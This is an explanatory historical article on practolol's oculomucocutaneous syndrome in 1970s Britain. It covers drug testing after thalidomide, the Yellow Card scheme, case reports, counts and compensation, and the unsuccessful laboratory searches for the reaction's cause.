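# Practolol's Oculomucocutaneous Syndrome and Harms That No Test Was Designed to Detect

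## What was practolol, and how were new drugs checked in Britain in 1970?

Practolol was a heart drug that the British company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) sold from June 1970 as Eraldin. It was a beta-blocker, a type of drug that slows the heart by blocking the effects of adrenaline. Sydney Tierney, a Birmingham member of Parliament, cited an estimate in Parliament that more than 250,000 people had taken it for at least a year (Hansard, 1976). In 1974 specialists linked the drug to a combination of eye and skin damage that no one had described before, and soon afterwards to scarring inside the abdomen. Doctors came to call the reaction the oculomucocutaneous syndrome, and ICI withdrew practolol from general use in 1975. Neither the animal studies nor the clinical trials had revealed the syndrome, although the drug had gone through the checks that Britain introduced after the thalidomide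 disaster.

### What a beta-blocker does

When a person runs or is frightened, adrenaline and the related chemical noradrenaline make the heart beat faster and harder. They do this by attaching to receptors, which are molecules on the surface of cells that respond to particular chemical signals. *The beta1-adrenergic receptor in the heart* recounts how the pharmacologist Raymond Ahlquist sorted the receptors for adrenaline into two types, alpha and beta, in 1948. Beta receptors produce the effects on the heart. A beta-blocker occupies these receptors without activating them, which weakens adrenaline's effect, so the pulse slows and the heart muscle contracts less forcefully.

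This helps people with angina, the chest pain that comes on when the heart muscle runs short of oxygen. Their arteries cannot easily deliver more oxygen, but a heart that works less hard needs less. The Scottish pharmacologist James Black pursued this idea. *Evolution of β-blockers* reports that his father died of a heart attack while Black was at medical school, and that Black wanted to stop adrenaline from acting on the heart. He did the work at ICI, a chemical company that had entered medicine in 1936 through a small section of its dyestuffs division, according to the business history *Targeting the American Market for Medicines, ca. 1950s–1970s*. In the early 1960s the work led to propranolol (trade name Inderal), which doctors still prescribe widely.

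Propranolol had one serious drawback. It blocks beta receptors in the airways as well as the heart. Adrenaline normally acts on the airway receptors to relax the muscle around the breathing tubes and let more air through. When propranolol blocks them, the airways can tighten, which is dangerous for people with asthma. The drug was therefore a poor choice for patients with both heart and lung disease.

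In 1967 A. M. Lands and colleagues showed that beta receptors fall into two groups: beta-1, which play the larger part in stimulating the heart, and beta-2, which matter more for opening the airways. A drug that mainly blocked beta-1 receptors would calm the heart and largely spare the lungs. Practolol was such a drug, and pharmacologists call it "cardioselective". Yet Quirke (2006), in *Putting Theory into Practice*, a history of ICI's beta-blockers drawn from the company's archive, found no mention of beta-1 and beta-2 receptors in ICI's research reports before October 1973, more than three years after practolol went on sale.

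ICI also had commercial reasons to want a second beta-blocker. Quirke notes that three rival companies launched their own at around the same time, including Ciba with oxprenolol. *Oxprenolol and practolol*, a short assessment for prescribers from the period, reports that Ciba and ICI both claimed that their new products were less likely than propranolol to bring on heart failure or asthma.

Alfred Morris, a junior health minister, told Parliament in 1976 that practolol had been an advance because doctors could give it to heart patients who also had asthma or bronchitis. Davies, however, in *A review of beta-blockers and their use in general practice* (1976), advised extreme caution in giving selective beta-blockers to patients with obstructed breathing. In theory these drugs should hardly affect the airways, but in practice they did not fully protect such patients. Practolol was also rather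 less effective than propranolol at lowering blood pressure, and some trials suggested the same for angina, so there was little reason to prefer it for patients with healthy lungs.

### What thalidomide had changed

Until the early 1960s, a British company could sell a new medicine without satisfying any independent body that it was safe or that it worked. That changed because of thalidomide, a West German sedative that reached Britain in April 1958 and that its manufacturer promoted for morning sickness. Taken in early pregnancy, it stunted the limbs and damaged the internal organs of the unborn child. TSO's *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* (2004), an official review, reports about 10,000 cases worldwide, more than 500 of them in the United Kingdom. The drug left the British market in December 1961. Kenneth Robinson, later minister of health, told Parliament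 in 1963 that the public had suddenly realised that "any drug manufacturer could market any product, however inadequately tested".

By then reform was under way. In November 1962 the government published interim advice from a medical sub-committee on drug safety (reproduced in Hansard, 1962). The sub-committee's final report, in March 1963, proposed a permanent Committee on Safety of Drugs with expert panels on toxicity, on clinical trials and effectiveness, and on adverse reactions. The physician Sir Derrick Dunlop became the committee's first chairman.

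The company first gave a new drug to animals, often in doses far higher than a patient would take, and examined the animals for damage. It then tried the drug in patients to find out whether it worked and what side effects it had. The committee looked at the results and decided whether to clear the drug for sale. Practolol went through all these steps, and the committee cleared it in 1970.

Practolol later received a full legal licence without any further examination. The Medicines Act 1968 introduced product licences, with a "licence of right" for the thousands of medicines already in chemists' shops. Any product on the market by 1 September 1971 was eligible. ICI was selling practolol by then, so the drug received its licence automatically.

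Morris said these checks were meant to keep "clearly hazardous or ineffective new drugs" off the market. They could miss rare reactions because few people take a drug before it goes on sale. The TSO review says that even in 2004 the number could be as low as 1,500. If a reaction affects one patient in 5,000, there is about a three in four chance that a group of 1,500 will include no cases. Morris told Parliament that to find such reactions beforehand, companies would need trials of many thousands of patients, which would be very expensive and would delay useful drugs for people who needed them.

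Morris was defending his own department's system, and historians have been more critical of it. In *Testing times*, Abraham and Davis (2006) compared Britain with the United States and concluded that thalidomide had not led to the strict control that the British public imagined. They describe a culture of "reluctant regulation" that was still optimistic and trusting. Their criticism that regulators demanded too little may well be fair, but some harms are hard to find however much a regulator demands, because nothing known about the drug suggests where to look.

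### Predictable and idiosyncratic reactions

Many of a drug's unwanted effects are its intended effect in the wrong place or to excess. Pharmacologists call these reactions predictable because they follow from the drug's known action, and they generally get worse as the dose rises. Beta-blockers, for example, can slow the heart too much or tighten the airways. They can also weaken the heartbeat enough to push a failing heart into outright failure, which happened to between one patient in 20 and one in 300 in the studies that Davies cites, mostly at the very start of treatment. Anyone who understood beta receptors could have predicted these effects before the first patient took the drug, and could have chosen to monitor pulse, blood pressure and the force of a breath.

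An idiosyncratic reaction does not follow from the drug's known action. It usually affects only a small share of the people who take the drug, at doses the rest tolerate, and the reason tends to be something unusual about those patients. A penicillin rash is a familiar example, since nothing about how penicillin kills bacteria would lead anyone to expect itchy skin. Davies mentions an early example with practolol, a 1973 report of patients on the drug who developed an illness resembling lupus, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. Blocking a receptor in the heart gives no reason to expect either that illness or the oculomucocutaneous syndrome.

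The line between predictable and unpredictable reactions is not perfectly sharp, because a drug's known action is an imperfect guide to its effects. In one study, 4% of patients taking beta-blockers developed Raynaud's phenomenon, in which the fingers turn cold and white, although in theory these drugs should not reduce blood flow to the skin. The distinction still matters a good deal for testing, because testers know what to look for when a reaction is predictable.

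### The Yellow Card scheme

Dunlop's committee did not expect tests before sale to catch everything. On 4 May 1964 Dunlop wrote to every doctor in the United Kingdom, and a few weeks later to every dentist, asking them to report "any untoward condition in a patient which might be the result of drug treatment". They were to use reply-paid yellow cards, and the arrangement soon became known as the Yellow Card scheme. Within the scheme's first year, the committee was receiving up to 100 cards a week.

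Reporting was voluntary. A doctor who suspected that a drug had made a patient ill could fill in a card and post it to the committee, without having to prove the link. Dunlop wanted the cards quickly, and he promised that the committee would keep them confidential and that no one would use them to discipline doctors or to question the cost of their prescriptions. The committee gathered the cards, from 1967 with the help of a computer, and looked for illnesses that were repeatedly reported with the same drug. When it found one, it investigated and, if necessary, issued a warning. By 1970 coroners could also send in reports, but patients could not.

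Doctors reported a harm when they suspected that a drug might have caused it. An *adverse event* is anything bad that happens to a patient who is taking a drug, whether or not anyone blames the drug. A *suspected adverse reaction* is an adverse event that someone believes the drug may have caused. Suppose a man starts taking tablets for his blood pressure and two weeks later falls off a ladder and breaks his wrist. That is an adverse event. It becomes a suspected adverse reaction if his doctor asks how he came to fall, hears that he felt dizzy, and remembers the new tablets. Without that suspicion, the doctor would not send a yellow card to the committee.

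Nobody asked doctors to write down every event regardless of its supposed cause, so the scheme had no record of events they put down to bad luck, old age or some other disease. If fifty men on the same tablets had each fallen off a ladder and broken a wrist, and each had seen a different doctor, the committee would not have heard about the falls.

It also lacked a denominator, the number of people who had taken the drug. Forty cards describing a rash would be alarming if 4,000 people were using the drug and perhaps unremarkable if 400,000 were, and the committee could not tell from the cards which was true. The count of forty was also unreliable, because an unknown number of other doctors would have seen the same rash and not reported it. The TSO review points out that without reliable figures for users and reactions, no one can work out from yellow cards how often a drug causes a reaction.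 In Hansard (1965), Robinson, by then minister of health, already warns that doctors' reports are not a reliable indicator of risk until someone has investigated them.

It was still a sensible design. It was simple, it covered the whole country, and a single attentive doctor could start an inquiry with a postcard. It worked best when doctors already associated the reaction with drugs. Morris noted that doctors had fairly quickly identified medicines that cause anaemia, but that when a reaction is infrequent and unexpected, its connection to a drug may take a long time to emerge. Testers had no reason to look for a new type of idiosyncratic reaction before a drug went on sale, and a doctor who saw one afterwards had no particular reason to suspect the drug.

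Practolol went on sale in June 1970, the second beta-blocker to reach the British market. A written answer in Hansard lists its uses as high blood pressure, angina and disorders of heart rhythm. On 25 June the Committee on Safety of Medicines met for the first time, under Professor E. F. Scowen. It replaced Dunlop's committee and took over the yellow cards.

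## What did practolol do to patients, and how was the cause found?

Doctors had been prescribing practolol for four years before anyone published a link between the drug and the illness later called the oculomucocutaneous syndrome. The most common symptoms were a rash or dry, sore eyes, which often appeared only after the patient had taken the tablets for more than a year. Some patients also went deaf. In a smaller group, scar tissue bound the loops of the bowel together and blocked it.

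### The skin

Rashes were the most common complaint. In 1974 Felix, Ive and Dahl described 21 patients who developed rashes while taking practolol. According to Davies's summary, some of the rashes looked like eczema and others like lichen planus, which causes itchy, flat-topped bumps. The most distinctive kind resembled psoriasis, in which the skin thickens into red, scaly patches. Three of the 21 also had apparently permanent eye damage, including ulcers on the cornea (the clear front of the eye) and eyelids that had turned outward.

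*Aggravation of psoriasis and occurrence of psoriasiform cutaneous eruptions induced by practolol* (Søndergaard, Wadskov and colleagues, 1976) describes 12 patients examined in Copenhagen who had taken practolol for angina or high blood pressure. Eight took 300 milligrams a day and four took 200. Two had symptoms within a month. In the other ten, symptoms began 10 to 26 months after the first tablet, with an average of 18 months.

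Five of the 12 had the psoriasis-like rash, with dry, red, slightly itchy patches on the limbs and trunk and thickened skin on the palms and soles. Two had severe inflammation, with skin flaking off over large areas. Three more had had ordinary psoriasis for at least 20 years, and practolol made it worse and very hard to treat. One of them, a 68-year-old man, stayed on practolol for two years after his skin deteriorated. His doctors raised his dose of methotrexate, a strong drug for severe psoriasis, but this did not help. His skin improved considerably once he stopped taking practolol.

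In the patients with no history of psoriasis, the rash began to fade within days of the last tablet and was gone after three weeks. Five of the 12 then volunteered to take the drug again. All five had skin symptoms within three days, although four had originally taken practolol for at least 16 months before any appeared. This kind of test, called a rechallenge, gives strong evidence that a drug is to blame, because a rash is unlikely to disappear and return in step with the tablets by coincidence. The team stopped asking patients with eye symptoms to take part once it realised that the eye damage might not heal.

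### The eyes

*Untoward effects associated with practolol administration* (Wright, 1975) described 27 patients with eye damage from practolol. The paper's subtitle was "oculomucocutaneous syndrome", from the Latin words for eye, mucous membrane and skin.

Wright's 27 patients produced too few tears. Their eyes became dry enough to inflame the cornea and the conjunctiva, the thin membrane that covers the white of the eye and lines the eyelids. The conjunctiva also scarred and shrank. Three patients lost most of their sight, but most kept good vision. The patients' symptoms improved when they stopped taking practolol, but most still produced too few tears.

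Dunlop and Logan's *Sclerosing peritonitis due to practolol simulating an ovarian tumour* describes how the damage progressed in patients who kept taking the tablets. The dry eye became inflamed and the surface of the cornea began to break down, which could lead to ulcers and loss of sight. Scarring also made the pockets behind the eyelids shallower, and in bad cases the lid stuck to the eyeball or turned inward. The paper notes that doctors had reported the more severe changes only in patients who stayed on practolol because nobody had recognised the syndrome. Recognising it early could therefore save a patient's sight.

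### The abdomen, ears and lungs

The peritoneum is a thin, slippery membrane that lines the abdominal wall and covers the bowel, which lets loops of bowel slide over one another. In sclerosing peritonitis, it thickens and scars. The scar tissue can bind the loops together until food can no longer pass, and a surgeon then has to cut them free.

Brown, Read and colleagues (1974), in *Sclerosing peritonitis, an unusual reaction to a β-adrenergic-blocking drug (practolol)*, described three women who came to hospital with abdominal symptoms. Surgeons found massive bands of scar tissue in their abdomens. Such bands often form after an operation, but one of the women had never had abdominal surgery. Practolol was the only common factor the doctors could find in the three medical histories. They then found four similar cases through the Committee on Safety of Medicines.

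This part of the syndrome could appear long after a patient stopped taking the drug. Dunlop and Logan's own patient was a woman of 68 who had taken practolol for three years for high blood pressure. In 1974 her eyes became dry, and an eye department found a deep ulcer on her left cornea. The doctors suspected practolol and stopped it, and her eyes improved. Eighteen months later, in October 1975, she came to the Ulster Hospital near Belfast with cramps and a lump that reached up to her navel. Her doctors provisionally diagnosed an ovarian tumour, but she was so frail that they at first sent her home without operating. She came back a month later, vomiting, and they operated. They found loops of small bowel matted together by scar tissue, and no tumour. She recovered slowly.

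Other patients also fell ill after they stopped taking practolol, as Gerard Vaughan, a health minister, confirmed in Hansard (1979). Stopping the drug at the first symptoms cleared the rash and usually helped the eyes, but did not reliably prevent harm to the abdomen.

Wright also reported ulcers in the nose and other mucous membranes, fluid in the middle ear, and damage to the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that turns sound into nerve signals. Some patients had pleurisy, an inflammation of the membrane around the lungs. Erwteman, Braat and van Aken (1977), in *Interstitial pulmonary fibrosis*, later reported scarring within the lung itself as a new side effect. Doctors also described six patients who became breathless after surgery for practolol peritonitis. The membrane around their lungs had thickened with scar tissue, much as the lining of the abdomen had.

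### A new combination of familiar illnesses

Nearly every part of the syndrome resembled a condition doctors already knew. Psoriasis is common, and so are dry eyes and deafness at the age when people tend to develop heart disease. Roland Moyle, another health minister, pointed out in Hansard (1976) that skin and eye reactions like these can occur spontaneously, so nobody could be certain that practolol had caused every case. Even under a microscope, the Danish patients' skin had some features of early psoriasis. Søndergaard and colleagues thought in 1975 that doctors could usually distinguish the reaction from psoriasis by careful examination, but by then skin specialists knew what to look for.

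The peritonitis was stranger, because disease of the peritoneum is rare except after surgery. On its own, though, it looked like an unexplained surgical problem or, in the Belfast case, a tumour. No one had previously described a single illness that dried and scarred the eyes, produced a rash like psoriasis, and in some patients later affected the ears or the abdomen. Other beta-blockers did not seem to cause this combination. Søndergaard and colleagues warned that they might, since doctors had reported rashes with several of them, but many patients who had reacted to practolol took other beta-blockers without trouble.

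A doctor who saw one part of the syndrome could therefore give it an ordinary diagnosis. The man in Copenhagen had psoriasis, and his doctors treated him for it.

### From the first reports to withdrawal

In 1973, doctors reported a lupus-like illness in a few patients taking practolol. The illness responded when the patients stopped the drug and took steroids, and doctors already knew that other medicines could cause something similar. David Owen, then a health minister, later said in Hansard that the Committee on Safety of Medicines had received a number of reports about practolol before June 1974, but none that caused serious concern.

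That changed with a letter in the *British Medical Journal* on 8 June 1974, *Skin reactions to practolol* (1974). Tierney, whose speech in Hansard includes the fullest official chronology, told Parliament that the letter described patients with inflamed eyes and rashes, and suggested that practolol was the only thing they had in common. In July Scowen, the committee's chairman, met ICI to discuss the reports. They agreed that ICI should write to every doctor and pharmacist, although few cases were known at that point. ICI's letter, sent on about 12 July, advised doctors to stop practolol at once in any patient with the eye and skin symptoms, and to report such patients to ICI and the committee.

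These requests brought in more cases, and ICI sent a second warning on 9 October. In the last three months of the year, the *British Medical Journal* published Felix, Ive and Dahl's 21 cases and separate reports on the skin and the eyes. The *Lancet* published Brown and colleagues' paper on peritonitis on 21 December, and early in 1975 it printed three more letters on peritonitis within two pages.

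The committee issued its own warning in January 1975, advising all doctors to watch every patient on practolol carefully. Wright's series followed in March. On 18 April ICI sent a third letter, mainly about the peritonitis. On 30 July 1975, ICI and the committee ended sales through retail pharmacies and restricted practolol to emergency hospital treatment of certain abnormal heart rhythms.

Some patients still went on taking practolol. One of Tierney's constituents said he took it until June 1976, mostly on repeat prescriptions that he ordered by telephone without seeing his doctor. His pharmacist had been questioning the prescription for months, and he stopped because the pharmacy ran out. Teeling Smith (1982), in *Adverse Reactions and the Community*, dates the withdrawal of all oral forms of practolol to September 1976.

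Members of Parliament asked why the committee had waited six months longer than ICI to warn doctors. Vaughan answered in 1979 that the committee had agreed to let ICI write first, and had stepped in when the reports became more numerous and more severe. Morris had told Parliament in 1976 that heart specialists had advised the committee that taking patients off the drug suddenly could be dangerous. Abraham and Davis are more critical, arguing that British regulators were reluctant to issue warnings and wanted certainty before they would withdraw a product.

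The danger of stopping a heart drug suddenly was a good reason not to withdraw practolol immediately. It does not explain the late official warning, since the committee could have told doctors in July 1974 to watch for the syndrome and to change the treatment gradually. The delay also mattered because ICI's first letter dealt only with patients who already had symptoms. Others could keep taking the drug, and some would have been partway through the year or more that the reaction often took to appear. Still, about 14 months passed between the first letter and the restriction of July 1975, compared with four years between the launch and the first letter.

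### Why specialists noticed first

Morris told Parliament that specialists made the discovery after other doctors referred the more severe cases to them. They realised that new kinds of skin and eye reaction were occurring almost exclusively in people who were taking or had taken practolol. After seeing a number of these patients, they told ICI.

A family doctor was in a much worse position to see the pattern than a specialist at an eye clinic, which took referrals from many practices. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in every 100 people on a drug develops an unusual eye disease, and that each practice has five patients taking it. About one practice in 20 would have a single case, and only about one in 1,000 would have two or more. A doctor with one case would see an older person with dry eyes and have nobody to compare them with. An eye clinic that takes referrals from 300 such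 practices would see about 15 cases.

The specialists had also seen many patients with ordinary dry eyes or psoriasis, so they could more easily recognise a case that did not fit. If several such cases arrived within a year or two, it was natural to ask what the patients had in common.

The long delay between the first tablet and the first symptom also made the link harder for family doctors to spot. People readily suspect a medicine they began last week, but a patient who had been taking practolol for 18 months, and whose heart was better for it, had less reason to blame it for a rash. If he also renewed his prescription by telephone, his doctor might not see the rash.

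Even specialists tended to see only part of the illness. A patient might take a rash to one clinic, sore eyes to another and a blocked bowel to a surgeon, while the doctor who had prescribed practolol was focused on the heart. Teeling Smith describes the reports building up gradually, first of rashes, then of eye problems and finally of bowel problems.

Doctors' case reports raised the alarm about practolol, not the Yellow Card scheme. The scheme became useful once doctors knew what to ask about, as when Brown and colleagues found their four extra cases through the committee. Drug harms were commonly discovered through case reports. Venning (1983), in *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III*, traced how 18 important reactions were discovered and found that the first alert was almost always an anecdotal report. Teeling Smith remarks that individual doctors' case reports exposed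 the harms of thalidomide in 1961 and still did so for practolol in 1974, ten years after Britain had built a national system to detect such harms.

### Counting the cases

Ministers gave Parliament running totals of the practolol reports that the Committee on Safety of Medicines had received. The total for November 1977 included 25 deaths (Hansard, 1978), and ministers updated the figures in later answers, up to Hansard (1981).

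| Date | Reports received | Deaths among them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| During 1974 | 460 | not given | Hansard |
| 15 September 1976 | about 1,000 | not given | Hansard |
| 30 November 1977 | about 1,620 | 25 | Hansard |
| May 1979 | about 2,300 | 36 | Hansard |
| 1 February 1981 | about 2,450 | 40 | Hansard |

The most detailed breakdown, in Hansard (1978), covers the 2,185 reports received by 30 November 1978. They contained about 1,256 mentions of skin reactions, 1,130 of eye damage, 309 of deafness, 197 of sclerosing peritonitis and 589 of other illnesses. The total is nearly 3,500, or about 1.6 conditions per report, which means that many patients had more than one part of the syndrome. Peritonitis was comparatively uncommon but was often the part that caused death. By August 1976 the committee knew of 12 patients who had died after surgery for it.

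According to the same answer, most of the suspected reactions had occurred in 1974 or earlier, even though most of the reports arrived later. If "most" means more than half, at least 1,090 of the 2,185 reports concerned people who were already ill by the end of 1974. The committee had received 460 reports during that year and apparently few before it. So roughly 600 people, and perhaps many more, had the reaction by the end of 1974, but their doctors did not report it until 1975 or later.

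Many of those doctors had presumably seen the symptoms at the time but had no reason to connect them with the drug, so they had not sent in a yellow card. A rash that a doctor had diagnosed as psoriasis in 1973 became a suspected reaction to practolol only after the doctor had read a warning letter and thought back. The timing of the reports therefore reflects when doctors heard of the syndrome more than when patients fell ill. Morris told Parliament that ICI's first letter had prompted doctors to report additional cases, and its second still more.

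Many patients also did not know that practolol might explain their condition. Tierney began with a single case in his Birmingham constituency and found six more soon after a local newspaper, the *Sunday Mercury*, ran an article in July 1976. By early August, an action group for the West Midlands had found another 60. Most of these patients had learned of the possible link only from the newspapers. Tierney concluded that the official count, then nearly 500 eye reactions and a similar number of skin reactions, was far too low.

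The later figures partly support him, because the total more than doubled between September 1976 and February 1981, when hardly anyone was still taking the drug. But newspaper articles and the prospect of compensation would have led some people with ordinary psoriasis or dry eyes to blame practolol, and Vaughan warned in 1981 that at least some of the reports described coincidences. The peritonitis reports, which tripled from 64 in September 1976 to 197 in November 1978, are harder to explain that way because very few people develop the condition by chance. Some of the increase may be new cases in people who had stopped taking practolol, and the rest suggests that doctors had missed many old ones.

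### How many people took practolol?

These counts cannot give a risk without a denominator, and the published figures for practolol's use disagree by a factor of four.

Owen told Parliament in 1976 that sales of practolol came to around 250,000 patient-years of treatment. A patient-year is one person taking the drug for one year, so the figure could mean 250,000 people who took it for a year each or 125,000 who took it for two. Owen would say only that there had been "many thousands" of patients. Tierney, who had put the question to him, seems to have treated patient-years as patients when he gave his own estimate that August.

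Teeling Smith puts the total at about one million patient-years by September 1976. Extra sales cannot explain the difference from Owen's figure, because practolol had been restricted to hospitals since the summer of 1975. Most likely, Owen was counting British sales and Teeling Smith was counting sales in every country where ICI sold the drug, including Denmark, but this is a guess because neither of them says so.

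The choice of figure greatly changes the estimated risk. The 2,450 reports received by 1981 amount to about one for every 100 patient-years on Owen's figure and one for every 400 on Teeling Smith's. Teeling Smith sets his million patient-years beside "somewhere over 1000 cases of damage", which is close to the British committee's count for the same month. If the cases are British and the patient-years are worldwide, dividing one by the other makes practolol look about four times safer than it was. Owen's figure is the better match for the British reports, but one report per 100 patient-years is still only a rough guide because the count of reports is unreliable.

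### Compensation

In 1975, ICI voluntarily set up a compensation scheme for patients who could show that practolol had permanently injured them, but maintained that it had no legal liability. A minister explained to Parliament that, under the law at the time, a company had to pay damages only if someone proved it had been negligent (Hansard, 1976). Negligence would have been difficult for a patient to prove, because no test had predicted the reaction.

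By July 1980, ICI's compensation scheme had received more than 2,600 claims. About 1,300 claimants had accepted payments, about 230 claims were still open, and ICI had rejected over 1,000 because the medical evidence did not show permanent injury from practolol. The payments are a rough check on the yellow card reports, because claimants needed medical evidence of lasting harm, while doctors needed only a suspicion to file a report. The payments suggest that practolol permanently injured at least 1,300 people, although ICI itself judged the evidence.

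In 1981 Roger Thomas, a member of Parliament, asked the government to arrange for an independent tribunal to re-examine claimants' medical records. Vaughan replied that the scheme was outside the government's control, and that anyone who believed practolol had injured them could still sue ICI (Hansard, 1981).

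## Why could no laboratory test be aimed at this reaction?

A *targeted test* looks for a harm that somebody has named in advance. To build one, a laboratory needs to know the harm, a measurable sign of it, and an animal, a tissue or a group of patients in which it occurs. Before 1974 nobody had any of these for the practolol reaction. Once doctors had described the syndrome, they could supply the first two, but researchers then spent years looking for an animal or a tissue that reproduced it and did not find one.

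Researchers could test whether practolol tightened the airways because they already knew of the danger from propranolol and had plenty of patients with asthma whose breathing they could measure. In 1971, about a year after practolol's launch, the *Lancet* published a plea for caution over giving it to asthmatics.

Nothing comparable suggested that practolol might harm the eyes, the skin or the abdomen. The measurements themselves were not difficult. An eye doctor can check whether a patient makes enough tears by hanging a strip of filter paper over the lower lid and seeing how far the moisture spreads in five minutes, a method that dates from 1903. But a heart specialist running a trial of practolol had no particular reason to measure tears.

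A company could in principle look for everything that can go wrong in a body, including dry eyes, and companies did something like this in animals. At the end of a toxicity study, pathologists examine the main organs and record whatever looks abnormal. This is closer to an *open-ended search*, in which examiners do not decide in advance which harm to look for. Pathologists could have found the practolol reaction this way before anyone had named it, but only if the animals developed it.

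### Animals that stayed healthy

Another long-term animal study of practolol was already in progress when the reactions came to light. Morris told Parliament in August 1976 that the investigators had examined these animals very carefully for damage to the eyes or skin, or any other harm, and had found none (full statement in Hansard).

This is better evidence than the animal tests from before the launch. An examiner in 1969 might have overlooked a dry eye, which is much less likely when people are checking for it. Still, Morris did not give the species, the doses or the number of animals. If the reaction was about as rare in animals as in patients, a few dozen animals could easily have escaped it by chance.

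Another possibility was that animals handled the drug differently. The liver turns many drugs into other compounds, called metabolites, and sometimes a metabolite does the damage. The drug will then look safe at almost any dose in a species that does not make the harmful metabolite. Researchers examined this possibility for practolol by comparing six species in a study published in 1979. They gave each animal 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight by mouth, more than 20 times the dose per kilogram for an average-sized patient taking 300 milligrams a day. They labelled the drug with radioactive carbon so they could follow it into the urine and the breath.

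In four of the species, most of the drug that reached the urine was unchanged practolol, which made up between 50% and 90% of the radioactivity there. Rats, guinea-pigs and rabbits removed the acetyl group, a small cluster of atoms at one end of the molecule, from about 5% of the dose, and mice from 8–14%. People also leave most of the drug unchanged, so the four species were reasonable stand-ins for patients in this respect. *Polymorphic Metabolism of the β-Adrenoreceptor Blocking Drugs and its Clinical Relevance* (Smith, 1985) lists practolol among the water-soluble beta-blockers that the body barely metabolises, unlike fat-soluble ones such as propranolol, which it breaks down almost completely.

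The other two species, marmosets and hamsters, were unusual. Marmosets, a type of small monkey, removed the acetyl group from about 57% of the dose. Only a quarter of the dose appeared in their urine within four days, and practolol without its acetyl group accounted for over 30% of the radioactivity there. Hamsters mostly hydroxylated the drug, which means they attached an oxygen and hydrogen pair to its ring. The product, 3-hydroxypractolol, made up 11% of the radioactivity in their urine. Another 48% seemed to be the same compound joined to something else, and only 35% was unchanged practolol.

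Because of these differences, the six species together covered most of the obvious possibilities. Rats and rabbits should have shown eye damage if practolol itself was poisonous to the eyes, and marmosets or hamsters should have fallen ill if one of the two main metabolites was to blame. Laboratories had tested toxicity extensively in both groups, but the researchers concluded that nobody had found an animal model for the human reaction.

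In a separate experiment, researchers gave hamsters radioactive practolol and found that some of the radioactive material lodged in the eye, part of it bound so tightly that they could not extract it. They also gave the hamsters three different chemicals that alter the activity of drug-processing enzymes in the liver. All three changed the mixture of metabolites in the urine and in the eye, but none significantly changed how much material stuck to the eye. The tightly bound part was neither practolol nor 3-hydroxypractolol, and the researchers did not identify it. Hamsters did not get the disease, although the eye was one of the organs affected in patients. A toxicologist who had seen this binding in 1969 might well have examined the hamsters' eyes more closely, but would have found them healthy.

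### The search for an antibody

The timing of the illness suggested that the immune system was involved. The Danish patients who volunteered to take practolol again developed symptoms far sooner than most of them had the first time, as people with allergies often do. The immune system can take a long time to start reacting to a substance, but then responds quickly to the next exposure. An immune reaction could also explain why the animals stayed healthy, because it would depend on features of an individual person's immune system that a laboratory rat might not share.

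The first direct evidence came in March 1975, when the *British Medical Journal* printed a paper by H. E. Amos, W. D. Brigden and R. A. McKerron immediately after Wright's account of the eye damage. They had found antibodies that were associated with the reaction and bound to epithelial tissue. Antibodies are proteins that the immune system makes to recognise a particular target. Epithelium forms the surface of the skin and eye and lines the nose and mouth, so an attack on it would explain much of the syndrome's unusual distribution in the body. But damaged tissue can itself provoke antibodies, so their presence in someone who is already ill does not show whether they caused the illness.

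Evidence from people who took practolol and stayed well helps answer this question. *Practolol-induced autoantibodies and their relation to oculo-cutaneous complications* (Jachuck, Stephenson and colleagues, 1977) looked for autoantibodies, which are antibodies against the body's own tissues, in 51 heart patients on practolol and 204 who had never taken it. One autoantibody, antinuclear factor, attacks the nuclei of cells and is typical of lupus.

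| Autoantibody | Women on practolol (25) | Women not on it (58) | Men on practolol (26) | Men not on it (146) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antinuclear factor | 24% | 5% | 16% | 4% |
| Against thyroid cells | 16% | 10% | 20% | 6% |

Both antibodies were significantly more common in the patients on practolol, so the drug did seem to disturb the immune system, but it is unclear whether this had anything to do with the syndrome. Five of the 51 patients, four of them women, had skin or eye complications, and only one of the five had antinuclear factor. The percentages imply that about ten of the 51 had it, so it was about as common in patients without complications (about nine in 46) as in those with them (one in five). Three of the five had an antibody against stomach cells, but practolol did not appear to raise the level of that antibody. Jachuck and colleagues thought the group was too small to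 establish a connection either way, which is fair with only five cases.

Antinuclear antibodies also occur in patients taking drugs that do not cause the syndrome. *Antinuclear antibodies in patients receiving non-practolol beta-blockers* (1978) reports them in 7.0% of 767 patients under treatment for high blood pressure, compared with 2.4% of 2,470 healthy people. Beta-blockers other than practolol made no significant difference. Much of the excess was in patients taking methyldopa, an older blood pressure drug, 13.0% of whom had the antibodies. Laboratory screening of new drugs for these antibodies in the 1960s would therefore have given as much reason to worry about methyldopa as about practolol.

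Amos then pursued the more specific idea that practolol might provoke antibodies by way of a hapten, a small molecule that does not normally provoke them on its own but can when it attaches to a protein, because the immune system may treat the combination as foreign. Practolol itself does not readily attach to proteins, but in 1977 T. C. Orton and C. Lowery reported that when hamster liver enzymes processed it, some of the products bound to protein irreversibly. That same year, Amos and two colleagues described a test-tube system that used liver enzymes to reveal antibodies against a practolol metabolite. In 1978 Amos, B. G. Lake and J. Artis proposed that these antibodies might help cause the syndrome.

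This was the most testable of the immune hypotheses because it gave researchers a specific substance, a way to make it outside the body and an antibody to look for. People barely metabolise practolol, which counts slightly against the hypothesis, but a trace can be enough to cause an allergy.

A doctoral researcher at the University of Surrey later tried to identify the metabolite that the antibodies recognised. None of the patients' blood samples contained a measurable amount of the antibodies. The researcher repeated the work with the people who had established the technique and again found none. The thesis concluded that the samples that had given the original results must have been used up or spoiled.

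That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test. Nobody could rerun the original samples, and because doctors had stopped prescribing the tablets, there were no new patients in the early stages of the illness. The Surrey researcher also tried to produce the antibodies by injecting rabbits and guinea-pigs with metabolites bound to protein, but the animals made none. This second failure is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the preparation carried only about one metabolite molecule for every six protein molecules, one-sixtieth of the usual minimum of ten metabolite molecules per protein molecule.

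### Practolol itself as the cause

After failing to find the antibodies, the Surrey researcher studied fibroblasts, the cells that make collagen, the main protein in scar tissue. Practolol slowed the growth of human skin fibroblasts in a dish and reduced the collagen they made, with larger effects at higher doses, but its metabolites had neither effect. Very little practolol entered the cells, so it presumably acted on their outer membrane. It also reduced their uptake of leucine, a building block of protein, as much as it reduced collagen production, which suggested that the cells were short of raw material. The researcher concluded in the thesis that practolol itself was a more likely cause than a metabolite, and that susceptible patients were probably people whose cells were unusually sensitive to it.

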